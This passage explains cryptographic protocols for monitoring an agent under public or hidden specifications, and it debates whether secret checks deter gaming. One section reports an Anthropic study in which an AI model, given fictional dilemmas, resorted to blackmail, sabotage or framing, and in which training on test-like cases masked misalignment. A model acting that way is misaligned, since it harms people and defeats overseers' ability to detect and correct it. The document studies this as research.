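The System sends the four ciphertexts in random order. Suppose the Monitor holds E¹ and M⁰. It tries them on all four ciphertexts, and only the third in the list above opens, giving it N¹. Since N¹ is a random string, the Monitor cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. If the order were fixed, the position of the ciphertext that opened would reveal both input bits.

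The Monitor can identify the right ciphertext only if it can tell that decryption has worked. In Karimi's version, the System adds 100 bits of padding to each label before encrypting it, and the Monitor checks the padding. A wrong pair of keys passes the check with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

If the gate's output is the final verdict, the System also sends both output labels, marking which stands for 0 and which for 1. The Monitor compares the label it found with these two to determine the bit.

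The Monitor must also obtain the two input labels. The System knows e, so it can send E⁰ or E¹. But the Monitor may want to keep its state μ secret, so it cannot openly ask for M⁰ or M¹. The System cannot send both M⁰ and M¹ either, because the Monitor could then work out e, the System's private bit, by opening two ciphertexts and checking whether the labels inside matched. With E¹, it would find two different labels, N¹ and N⁰. With E⁰, it would find N¹ twice.

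### Choosing a label without revealing the choice

Oblivious transfer solves this problem. A sender holds two strings and a receiver holds a choice bit β. The receiver gets string number β and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn β. Karimi's implementation uses a three-message protocol by Mihir Bellare and Silvio Micali. Both sides work in a group of prime order q with a generator g, in which raising g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is infeasible. The Monitor is the receiver, and its choice bit is its state bit, β = μ.

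1. The System picks a random group element h and sends it.
2. The Monitor picks a random exponent k. It sets pk_β = gᵏ and makes the other key pk_{1−β} = h/gᵏ. It sends pk₀ and pk₁, in that order.
3. The System checks that pk₀ · pk₁ = h. For i = 0 and i = 1, it picks a random exponent rᵢ and sends the pair g^rᵢ and H(pkᵢ^rᵢ) ⊕ Mⁱ, where H is a hash function and ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit.

The hash masks the label. The Monitor knows k, so it can unmask its chosen label by raising g^r_β to the power k, which gives pk_β^r_β, and hashing the result. To unmask the other label, it would have to compute (h/gᵏ)ʳ from h/gᵏ and gʳ without knowing either exponent. This is the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers assume is infeasible in suitable groups.

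This small example uses the group formed by the powers of g = 2 modulo 23, which has 11 elements. The System sends h = 13. The agent's specification starts at μ[1] = 0, so the Monitor needs M⁰. It picks k = 3 and sends pk₀ = 2³ = 8 and pk₁ = 13/8 = 16. Modulo 23, 8 × 16 = 13, so the System's check succeeds. The System picks r₀ = 5 and r₁ = 2. It sends 2⁵ = 9 with M⁰ masked by H(8⁵) = H(16). It also sends 2² = 4 with M¹ masked by H(16²) = H(3). The Monitor computes 9³ = 16, hashes it and recovers M⁰.

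The System has seen only the keys 8 and 16. A Monitor that wanted M¹ and had picked k = 4 would have sent the same keys, since 2⁴ = 16 and 13/16 = 8. Because k is random, both explanations are equally likely, and the System cannot work out which is true, however much it computes. The secrecy of the System's other label is weaker, because it depends on the size of the group. In this tiny group, the Monitor could find by trial that 16 = 2⁴, compute 4⁴ = 3 and remove the second mask as well. In a group of realistic size, no known method does this in a feasible time.

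### The step that makes monitoring repeatable

To garble a whole circuit, the System draws a pair of labels for every wire. When one gate's output feeds another gate, the same pair serves as the first gate's output labels and the second gate's input labels. The Monitor starts with one label for each input wire and works through the gates in order until it reaches the outputs, getting from each gate it opens a key for the next.

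Yao's technique evaluates a circuit once, but a monitor has to evaluate it in every round and carry the state forward. Karimi gives two reasons against having the System garble a new, unconnected circuit each time. The parties would need oblivious transfer in every round, which takes at least three messages, and they would have to move the state from one circuit to the next, either in the clear or by further transfers.

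The open-specification protocol avoids both by connecting the circuits through their labels. In the setup phase, the System draws a pair of labels for each bit of μ[1], and the Monitor obtains one label from each pair by oblivious transfer. Each round r then runs as follows:

1. The System draws a fresh pair of random labels for each of its s output bits and for the output of each of the c gates.
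2. For the state inputs, it draws nothing new. In round 1 it uses the pairs from the setup phase. In every later round it uses the pairs that belonged to the state outputs of round r−1.
3. It garbles all the gates and sends the Monitor the 4c ciphertexts, one label for each bit of σ[r], and both labels of the flag wire, marked 0 and 1.
4. The Monitor opens the gates in order. It reads the flag by comparing its final label with the two marked ones, and it keeps the labels it found on the state outputs.

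At the end of round r, the Monitor therefore already holds the labels it needs as state inputs in round r+1. Nobody has to transfer the state again, and one message per round is enough. The System knows what both labels of each pair mean, but not which one the Monitor has reached. The Monitor has one label from each pair but does not know what it stands for. So neither side learns the state from the messages. (A System that knows μ[1] can of course compute the later states from its own outputs. The protocol cannot hide what follows from public information.)

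The System must use fresh labels for the state outputs in each round. If it reused the same two labels for a state bit, the Monitor would receive the same string whenever the bit had not changed, and could follow every change in the state without knowing what the labels meant.

The Monitor receives both labels of the flag wire, so this wire must not feed another gate. If it did, the Monitor could open several of that gate's ciphertexts and might deduce the gate's other input, just as it could read e if it held both M⁰ and M¹. Henzinger and colleagues therefore assume that no output wire of the circuit feeds a gate in the same round. If another gate needs the flag's value, the circuit has to compute that value again.

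### Two rounds with the agent

In round 1 of the earlier run, the agent sends an outside message without having read a record (a = 0, e = 1, μ = 0). In round 2 it reads a record (a = 1, e = 0, μ = 0). N1, N2 and N3 are the output wires of gates G1, G2 and G3. G4 computes the next state, T, and G5 computes the flag, F. As before, a superscript gives the bit that a label stands for.

In each round the System draws seven fresh pairs of labels: two for a and e and five for the gates. It sends 20 ciphertexts, four for each gate, as well as one label for a, one for e and the two marked flag labels. The Monitor opens one ciphertext per gate:

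| Gate | Keys in round 1 | Label found | Keys in round 2 | Label found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 = NAND(μ, μ) | M⁰, M⁰ | N1¹ | M⁰, M⁰ | N1¹ |
| G2 = NAND(a, a) | A⁰, A⁰ | N2¹ | A¹, A¹ | N2⁰ |
| G3 = NAND(e, μ) | E¹, M⁰ | N3¹ | E⁰, M⁰ | N3¹ |
| G4 = NAND(G1, G2) | N1¹, N2¹ | T⁰ | N1¹, N2⁰ | T¹ |
| G5 = NAND(G3, G3) | N3¹, N3¹ | F⁰ | N3¹, N3¹ | F⁰ |

The M⁰ of round 2 is the T⁰ that the Monitor found in round 1. All the other labels in round 2 are new strings, even where the table shows the same symbol. The superscripts are there to help the reader. The Monitor sees only random strings, apart from the flag labels and the initial M⁰, which it chose itself.

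In both rounds the Monitor learns that the flag is 0. At the end of round 2 it holds T¹, which records that the agent has read a customer record, but it cannot tell this string from the T⁰ it would have found if the agent had done nothing. It uses the string as the state input in round 3. If the agent neither reads nor sends anything in that round, the Monitor finds a fresh label that again stands for 1. When the agent writes to an outsider in round 4, G3 outputs 0 for the first time, and the Monitor obtains F¹.

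The Monitor can never open six of the 20 ciphertexts. G1, G2 and G5 each take the same wire as both inputs, and the Monitor never has both the 0-label and the 1-label of that wire, so two of the four ciphertexts in each of these gates are useless. The System sends them anyway because it treats all gates alike.

### What the theorem promises

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the protocol is correct and secure without specification hiding, as defined earlier, if both parties are semi-honest, the oblivious transfer is secure against semi-honest parties, the encryption is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, and the number of rounds is a fixed polynomial in the security parameter n. Security against chosen-plaintext attacks means that an attacker who can have messages of its choice encrypted under the secret key still cannot tell which of two messages a given ciphertext contains.

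The protocol uses public-key arithmetic only for the m oblivious transfers during setup. After that, the System needs only random strings and ordinary secret-key encryption.

This protocol relies much more on the System's honesty. The System garbles the circuit and the Monitor cannot see inside the ciphertexts, so a dishonest operator could garble a circuit whose flag is always 0. For a rule with no secrets, the protocol by itself is therefore little better than letting the operator report its own flags. It does more when the rule is public but its initial state is secret, as with the earlier payment limit. If the limit has 20 bits, the parties run 20 oblivious transfers during setup, and the labels carry the limit from round to round. The Monitor learns whether each payment was too high without learning the amount. The operator can still read and contest the form of the rule.

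### Why the labels are safe to reuse

The proof requires a simulator for each party. The System's is easy to build because, apart from the Monitor's optional answers, the System receives messages only during the oblivious transfers, and a secure oblivious transfer comes with a simulator for those messages.

The Monitor's simulator must generate garbled circuits without knowing σ. It draws one label for each wire, plus dummy keys for the inputs, and encrypts the same output label in all four ciphertexts of a gate, so the Monitor recovers that label whatever the gate was supposed to compute. On the flag wire, the simulator assigns the flag from the ideal setting to the label the Monitor will reach. The simulated run therefore produces the right verdicts, although nothing else in it depends on what the agent did.

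To show that a judge cannot tell a fake run from a real one, Henzinger and colleagues change the real run into the fake one gate by gate. The agent's run has five garbled gates in each of four rounds, so this takes 20 steps. If a judge could tell the first version from the last with advantage δ, its advantage on at least one step would have to be at least δ/20. They therefore only need to show that no single step is noticeable.

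Because the oblivious transfer is secure, a simulator that knows M⁰ but not M¹ can produce the Monitor's view of the setup phase. From then on, M¹ occurs only as a key. In round 1, three of G1's ciphertexts contain N1¹, and the fourth, which requires M¹ twice, contains N1⁰. The proof replaces this N1⁰ with N1¹. The Monitor lacks M¹, so it could notice the change only by breaking the encryption. N1⁰ now also occurs only as a key, in the ciphertexts of G4. The same argument applies to G2, because the System sends A⁰ but never A¹. The next change is in G4, where the Monitor holds N1¹ and N2¹ and opens the one ciphertext that contains T⁰. The other three contain T¹, and the Monitor lacks at least one key for each, so the proof replaces T¹ with T⁰ in all three.

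After that replacement, T¹ no longer appears in the contents of round 1. It remains in the run only as the key M¹ of round 2, because the System reuses the label. The Monitor therefore enters round 2 just as it entered round 1, with one label for the state, while the other occurs only as a key. The proof can treat the gates of round 2 in the same way, and then those of rounds 3 and 4. Reusing the labels is safe because the Monitor never obtains the second label of a pair, and the label it has is meant to be its key for the next round.

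The encryption must withstand chosen-plaintext attacks because, in round 2, the unknown key M¹ is used for three ciphertexts in G1 and two in G3. A scheme that is secure for only one message per key would not be enough. Henzinger and colleagues also rely on a lemma by Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas, which extends chosen-plaintext security from encryption under one key to encryption under two.

The argument also depends on the order of its steps. Henzinger and colleagues go from the circuit's inputs to its outputs. Karimi's thesis goes from outputs to inputs, and in that order the argument fails as written. If G4 were changed first, G1 would still encrypt N1⁰ while G4 used it as a key, and chosen-plaintext security does not cover a key whose encryption appears elsewhere in the run. The theorem still holds, because the argument works from inputs to outputs. For the same reason, the argument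 must take the rounds in order from first to last, although the thesis treats them as independent.

Karimi bounds the judge's total advantage from the garbled gates by c · ℓ · ε, where ℓ is the number of rounds and ε is the advantage an efficient attacker can gain against the encryption. This total is negligible if c and ℓ are polynomial in n.

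## The case for a secret specification

Researchers who design hidden-specification protocols give two reasons for hiding the specification. An operator who knows it may follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and a testing company may earn its income from the specification.

### Hospitals that hit the target

Henzinger and colleagues base their argument on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Their example is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which ties hospitals' funding to performance metrics. Many hospitals reorganised their work to improve the metrics, a pattern that a former NHS manager described as "hitting the target but missing the point". The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust neglected patients because it was pursuing financial targets.

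This is good evidence that hospitals game targets, but not that secrecy would have prevented the neglect. A financial target cannot work if it is secret, because the hospital has to know the target to budget for it. A secret rule about finances would also have missed the neglect. To catch it, a regulator would have needed a rule about care, and the hospital would have had to include data on care in its outputs. Secrecy could then have helped, because a hospital that didn't know which figures the rule covered would have had a reason to try to do well on all of them.

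In the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, Bevan and Hood similarly proposed assessing NHS hospitals more randomly, even though this would make the assessment less transparent (recounted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*). They compared this to an unseen exam, for which the safest preparation is to cover the whole syllabus. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their test would cover.

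Ederer and colleagues also collect examples of published measures that people have gamed. Some American law schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median admission scores used in a magazine's ranking, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Some American hospitals with public report cards avoided sick patients. Because none of this requires false data, an operator can game a specification in the same way while following the monitoring protocol exactly. The assumption that both parties are semi-honest therefore does not rule out such gaming.

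### Drones and testing companies

Koll and colleagues have the same worry about drone operators, who might game a traffic authority's monitor if they knew exactly what it checked. They also mention hackers, who might inject false measurements to make a dangerous flight look normal. Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, but a hacker could still copy the data of an ordinary flight, so authenticating the messages is a better defence.

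Testing companies have the commercial reason for secrecy mentioned earlier. Koll and colleagues cite an estimate that the global market in outsourced software testing was worth $4.54 billion in 2023. Gaming matters less here, because a client who pays for a test usually wants to find the faults. But secrecy makes the faults harder to fix. In Koll and colleagues' protocol, both sides learn only one number. It is positive if the design met the specification and negative if it did not, and its size indicates the margin. A client who learns that a chip failed narrowly still doesn't know which requirement it failed.

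This commercial argument does not apply to a public regulator, which has no specifications to sell. Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* that revealing a specification may undermine third-party verification. For a regulator, that depends on whether secrecy makes operators behave better.

### How much hidden checks deter

Economists have modelled this question, and a small example shows the main result. Suppose an operator's agent is subject to ten rules, and the Monitor can check only two of them. The operator pays a penalty of 100 for each breach the Monitor finds, and it obeys a rule if doing so costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it.

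Suppose the Monitor can check two of ten rules, and the penalty for breaking a checked rule is 100. If the Monitor announces which two it will check, the operator obeys those two, as long as obeying costs less than 100 per rule, and ignores the other eight. If the Monitor picks two at random and keeps the choice secret, it checks each rule with probability 0.2, so the expected penalty for breaking a rule is 20. If obeying costs 10 per rule, the operator then obeys all ten. If obeying costs 30 per rule, it obeys none, though it would have obeyed two if the Monitor had announced them.

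*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses this choice for high-stakes school tests, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. The best policy depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. For pupils who find learning difficult, it is better to announce exactly what the test requires.

The Monitor can also combine the two policies by publishing a shortlist of j rules and secretly checking two of them, which makes the expected penalty for breaking each listed rule 200/j. If obeying each rule costs 30, the operator will obey a list of six rules, because 200/6 is about 33, but not a list of seven, because 200/7 is about 29.

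| Cost of obeying one rule | Rules obeyed if the Monitor announces its two checks | Rules obeyed if it hides them among all ten | Rules obeyed with the best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In this example, announcing the exact checks is the best policy only if obeying costs between about 67 and 100 per rule.

Checks can also be concentrated in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that intermittent periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the strategy that minimises crime. Suppose the Monitor in the example can make two checks a day on average, and obeying costs 30 per rule per day. It could check four rules at random every second day and none on other days. Even if the operator knows which days have checks, it obeys all ten rules on those days, because the expected penalty for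 breaking a rule is then 40, more than the cost of obeying it. The operator therefore obeys an average of five rules a day.

Ederer and colleagues study another way secrecy can work. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier for them. Pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each task. If the employer publishes the rates, the worker concentrates on the easier task. They prove that no published scheme of this kind, not even a menu of contracts, can induce both types of worker to work on both tasks. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas, one favouring each task. A worker who dislikes risk will then balance the two tasks as a kind of insurance.

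The employer has to pay the worker more to accept this risk. Some transparent contract is better if the worker has no private information or is not averse enough to risk, or if the employer has little need for balance. Secrecy is better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or is very averse to risk while the employer measures performance accurately. A large company might treat a modest fine as an ordinary business cost, so uncertainty about the rule would do little to balance its behaviour, though the threat of having its agent shut down could do more.

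In all these models, people know what they are supposed to do. A driver knows the speed limit but not where the police are, and the worker knows both pay formulas but not which one will apply. The operator in the example can obey all ten rules only because it has seen them. The models therefore support secret checks on known duties, whereas a hidden specification also hides the duties. A Monitor can make such checks with the open-specification protocol by publishing a circuit that contains all ten rules and putting ten secret bits into the initial state μ[1] to select the two that count.

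The example also assumes that the Monitor can make only a few checks, but a circuit can usually make many. Checking ten rules as small as the one about customer records takes only about fifty gates. If the Monitor announced and checked all ten, the operator would obey them at any cost below 100, and secrecy would add nothing. Checks can still be limited if people have to investigate every flag, or if the Monitor has no reliable test for most of what it cares about. In the second case, secrecy helps only if the operator cannot guess which tests exist. A hospital, for example, can guess that its regulator finds waiting times easier to measure than kindness.

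### What happens when people guess wrong

An operator may also try to obey a secret rule and fail because it has misjudged it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this problem in lending. A bank keeps its scoring formula secret, and applicants try to work it out from the results of people they know. The bank has designed the formula to withstand gaming by applicants who know it exactly. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

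err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the bank's formula and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants adapt to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they adapt to the real formula. If the difference is positive, the bank would make better decisions by publishing.

A simple version of their model shows why a small misjudgement can matter so much. Suppose applicants who start with a score above 0 are creditworthy. Raising a score by one point costs one unit, and an approval is worth two. The bank anticipates this and sets its threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, every creditworthy applicant below 2 raises their score to 2 and gets the loan. Reaching 2 costs too much for applicants who aren't creditworthy, so the bank makes no mistakes.

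Suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and the applicants think it is 1.9. Those who score between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9, and the bank rejects them all. It also rejects those between 1.9 and 2, who think they already pass. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bank wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants because the applicants' guess was 0.1 too low. Guessing too high does much less harm. If the applicants think the threshold is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up, about 4% of the total.

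Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of applicants whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the error rate of the published formula. Secrecy can correct at most the mistakes that the published formula makes, so if it changes more than twice that many outcomes, it must introduce more mistakes than it corrects. The applicants whose outcomes change are all rejected, but would have been approved if the formula were public.

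They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform. They simulated how applicants would change details such as their available credit, and treated the platform's own risk scores as the truth. When applicants could learn from only a few examples, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about nine percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were rejected when a public formula would have approved them. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still raised the error rate by about four points. People with few connections on the platform did worse because they had fewer examples to learn from.

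Secrecy can also reduce the bank's errors, since applicants' mistakes sometimes help the bank. A bank that could predict their wrong guesses could design its formula around them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) nevertheless credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that a decision-maker facing strategic applicants can reduce its errors by releasing its formula in full.

A secret monitoring rule can mislead an operator in the same way. If the hidden payment limit is 1,000 and the operator believes it is 1,100, the operator may in good faith let its agent pay 1,050. The Monitor then receives a flag of 1, which doesn't show whether the operator was careless or guessed the limit wrong.

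### AI systems trained towards known tests

AI developers can train a model on a known test as well as study it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of such training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took such actions in 22% of cases.

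The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because these methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

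This experiment is a controlled demonstration of Goodhart's law. The separate audits remained informative because nobody had trained the model on similar cases. The same company ran the training and the audits, so the audits were not secret. The experiment therefore supports keeping a test out of training. When an outside Monitor cannot inspect how an operator trains its agent, secrecy is one way to do that.

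Kutasov and colleagues also found that training did carry over when it used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved results on the test as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. A developer can therefore teach the principles behind a test without making the test useless, which fits Bevan and Hood's comparison with an unseen exam on a known syllabus.

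Public tests can also get into training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark from 2024, asks AI models to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. The research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI presented evidence of leakage in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and called for more privately written tests.

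Both cases concern training on a test, and neither compares a known monitoring rule with a hidden one. A live monitor differs from a benchmark because it has no answers to memorise. An agent trained never to write to outsiders after reading a customer record stops writing to them. Training towards the rule is a success if stopping those messages is the Monitor's only goal. It becomes a problem if the rule is a proxy for a broader goal, such as keeping customers' data private. The agent might then copy a record into a shared document that outsiders can open, which the rule does not count as a message.

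SWE-bench Verified also illustrates the case against secrecy. OpenAI examined 138 of its problems that an earlier model had often failed to solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function name that was not in the problem description. The models could not see the tests, so they could fail with a correct solution. An honest operator can fail a secret specification in the same way. OpenAI's reviewers found these faults because they could read the tests, but nobody outside the Monitor can read a secret specification.

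OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less leakage. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company has withdrawn its endorsement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, responds by calling for every leaderboard to have a public audit trail, which should include the hidden requirements that the tests assume. A Monitor with a secret specification could publish such a trail only for rules it no longer uses.

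## How a protocol hides the specification from the system it monitors

In the open-specification protocol, the System garbles the circuit, so it must know how the gates are connected. For example, in the agent's circuit the output of G1 feeds G4, and the System uses one pair of labels for both ends of that connection. If the specification is secret, the System doesn't know that the connection exists, so it cannot match the labels.

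Swapping the roles would not help. If the Monitor garbled the circuit and the System evaluated it, the System would still have to know which gates each label could help open. The System would also need oblivious transfers in every round to get the labels for its own outputs without revealing those outputs.

In Henzinger and colleagues' protocol, the Monitor instead sends the System disguised material during setup. The System can use it to make matching labels without seeing which ones match.

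### Private function evaluation

Cryptographers call the general problem private function evaluation. One party holds an input x and the other holds a circuit for a function f. One or both should learn f(x), and neither should learn anything more. Katz and Malka (2011), in *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity*, recommend it for functions that are proprietary or classified. Holz, Kiss and colleagues (2020), in *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical*, mention credit checks and customer-specific insurance tariffs as applications.

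The oldest method uses a universal circuit, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1976. A universal circuit U takes a description of another circuit C and an input x, and outputs U(C, x) = C(x), for every C up to a certain size. Since U is public, the parties can garble it in the ordinary way and treat C as secret data.

This would work even with the open-specification protocol. The Monitor could publish U and put the description of its rule into the initial state μ[1], which oblivious transfer hides from the System. The next-state function would then copy the description from each round to the next.

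The drawback is that the universal circuit U is much larger than the circuit it hides. According to *Actively Secure Private Function Evaluation* (2014), hiding a Boolean circuit of g gates requires a universal circuit of size O(g · log g). Karimi's thesis gives a larger overhead factor of log² g. One specification that Henzinger and colleagues tested has 7,127 gates. Since log₂ 7,127 is about 12.8, the Monitor would have to evaluate many times more gates than that in every round.

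Katz and Malka removed the logarithmic factor, so the work their protocol requires grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. They used homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Cryptographers believed that such protocols were still slower in practice than universal circuits, according to Holz and colleagues, who optimised Katz and Malka's protocol and concluded that it was practical. Research continues, for example in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (2026).

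The monitoring protocol builds on Liu, Wang and Yiu's *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler* (2022), which lets two parties evaluate the same secret function repeatedly. Monitoring also needs a specification state that carries over from one evaluation to the next and stays hidden from both parties. Henzinger and colleagues added such a state, but their guarantee is weaker because they assume that both parties are semi-honest. Liu and colleagues also consider covert adversaries, who may break the rules but risk being caught.

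### Labels made from exponents

The System garbles each gate from its truth table, so if the circuit had several types of gate, the System would have to know the type of each one. Every gate is a NAND gate, so the protocol only has to hide the wiring.

An outgoing wire carries a bit out of a gate or into the circuit from outside, so μ, a and e count as outgoing wires. An incoming wire carries a bit into a gate, and every gate has two. Each incoming wire i comes from exactly one outgoing wire, π(i), and the Monitor keeps the map π secret. An outgoing wire may feed several gates or none.

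Both parties work in a group of prime order q, as in the oblivious transfer described earlier. The setup has four steps:

1. For each outgoing wire j that is not an output of the whole circuit, the Monitor picks a random group element gⱼ, called the wire's base label.
2. For each incoming wire i, the Monitor picks a random secret exponent tᵢ. It raises the base label of the wire's source to this exponent, and the result, vᵢ, is the base label of the incoming wire.
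3. The Monitor sends the System all the gⱼ and vᵢ. It keeps π and the exponents tᵢ to itself.
4. The System picks two random exponents, α₀ and α₁, to stand for 0 and 1 in the first round. The labels of outgoing wire j are gⱼ^α₀ and gⱼ^α₁. For each bit of μ[1], the Monitor obtains the right label by oblivious transfer.

Each round then runs as follows:

1. The System computes two labels for every wire that has a base label, by raising the base label to α₀ and to α₁.
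2. It picks two fresh exponents, β₀ and β₁, for the state outputs. The wire on which a state bit leaves the circuit has the same base label gⱼ as the wire on which that bit enters, so its labels are gⱼ^β₀ and gⱼ^β₁. For the flag, the System picks two random group elements.
3. It garbles every gate, with the incoming labels as keys and the outgoing labels as contents. It sends the Monitor the ciphertexts, one label for each bit of σ[r] and the two flag labels, marked 0 and 1.
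4. Whenever the Monitor has the label of an outgoing wire, it raises it to the power tᵢ to get the key for each incoming wire i that the wire feeds. In this way it works through the gates to the flag.
5. For the next round, the System uses β₀ as its new α₀ and β₁ as its new α₁.

The Monitor gets the right keys because the order of two exponents does not matter:

(g^α)^t = (g^t)^α

The Monitor holds t and receives g^α, while the System holds α and has received g^t. Both compute the same key, although neither has the other's exponent.

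Step 5 carries the state forward, much as in the open-specification protocol. At the end of a round, the Monitor holds gⱼ^β₀ or gⱼ^β₁ for each state bit, which is already a valid label for the next round.

### The agent's circuit modulo 23

The agent's circuit has six outgoing wires that need base labels: μ, a, e and the outputs of G1, G2 and G3, called N1, N2 and N3. Its five gates have ten incoming wires, so the Monitor sends 6 + 10 = 16 base labels at setup. In general it sends 3c + s − 1, where c is the number of gates and s the number of output bits. If each element has 2,048 bits, the agent's 16 labels take up 4,096 bytes, and the Monitor sends them only once.

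The powers of 4 modulo 23 form a group of order 11, which is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the wire a has the base label g = 4, and the Monitor picks t = 3 for the left input of G2. It sends 4 and 4³ = 18 to the System. The System picks α₀ = 5 and α₁ = 7.

In round 1 the agent reads no record, so a = 0 and the System sends the label 4⁵ = 12. The Monitor raises it to the power 3 and gets 12³ = 3. The System garbled G2 with the key 18⁵, which is also 3.

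The right input of G2 also comes from a but has its own exponent. If that exponent is 8, the System receives the base label 4⁸ = 9 for this input, and both sides arrive at the key 12⁸ = 9⁵ = 8. The System sees two seemingly unrelated base labels, 18 and 9, and cannot tell that both inputs of G2 come from the same wire.

The Monitor uses the keys 3 and 8 to open one ciphertext of G2. NAND(0, 0) is 1, so the ciphertext contains the 1-label of N2. If N2 has the base label 13, that label is 13⁷ = 9. The Monitor then raises 9 to the secret exponent of the connection from N2 to G4 and continues at G4.

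G4 gives the next state, which is 0 after round 1. If μ has the base label 18 and the System picked β₀ = 2, the Monitor finds 18² = 2. In round 2 the System uses 2 as its new α₀, so the Monitor already has the right label for μ = 0.

An output bit that the rule ignores gets a base label like any other, so the System cannot tell from the base labels which of its outputs the Monitor is checking.

### The Diffie–Hellman assumption and the theorem

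The oblivious transfer relied on the computational Diffie–Hellman problem: computing g^ab from g^a and g^b without knowing a or b. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, or DDH, is stronger. According to DDH, nobody can feasibly recognise g^ab even when they see it. If a, b and c are random exponents, no efficient algorithm can distinguish

(g^a, g^b, g^ab) from (g^a, g^b, g^c)

with more than a negligible advantage.

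Whether this is plausible depends on the group. It is false for the group of numbers from 1 to 22 under multiplication modulo 23, which has order 22. If g generates that group, g^x is a square exactly when x is even, and squares are easy to recognise. An attacker can therefore tell from g^a and g^b whether a and b are even, work out whether ab is even, and check whether the third element is consistent with that. A random element fails this check half the time.

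The squares alone form a group of order 11, where the check is useless because every element passes. The prototype by Henzinger and colleagues uses the same construction at a realistic scale, with the squares modulo a large prime p = 2q + 1, where q is also prime.

The security proof uses a consequence of DDH that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold proved. Take n random group elements g₁, …, gₙ that everyone can see. Either raise all of them to the same secret exponent a, or raise each to its own random exponent aᵢ. If DDH holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two results:

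(g₁^a, …, gₙ^a) from (g₁^a₁, …, gₙ^aₙ)

For n = 2, this is DDH in different notation. If g₁ = g and g₂ = g^b, the task is to tell whether the second result is g^ab or a random element.

The general case also follows from DDH. Suppose someone receives A = g^a, B = g^b and a third element Z, and wants to know whether Z = g^ab. They pick random exponents xᵢ and yᵢ and compute gᵢ = g^xᵢ · B^yᵢ and zᵢ = A^xᵢ · Z^yᵢ. If Z = g^ab, every zᵢ equals gᵢ^a. If Z is any other element, the zᵢ are random and independent of the gᵢ. An algorithm that could distinguish the two lists in the lemma could therefore be used to tell whether Z = g^ab.

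Henzinger and colleagues state that the protocol is correct and secure with specification hiding if the conditions for the open-specification protocol are met and the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption also holds in the group.

The proof again needs a simulator for each party. The System's simulator draws random group elements for all the base labels, 16 in the agent's case, and runs the oblivious transfer's own simulator.

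The Monitor's simulator makes fake gates, as in the open-specification protocol. It uses a separate random exponent for every label, whereas the real System uses only two per round for all the ordinary wires. Naor and Reingold's lemma shows that the Monitor cannot notice the difference. In the agent's four rounds, the System uses ten exponents: the first α₀ and α₁, and a new β₀ and β₁ in each round. The lemma deals with one exponent at a time, so after ten steps all the labels are independent random elements. The gate-by-gate argument for the open-specification protocol can then take over. (The preprint by Henzinger and colleagues counts one exponent per round where the protocol uses two, but the same argument works with two.)

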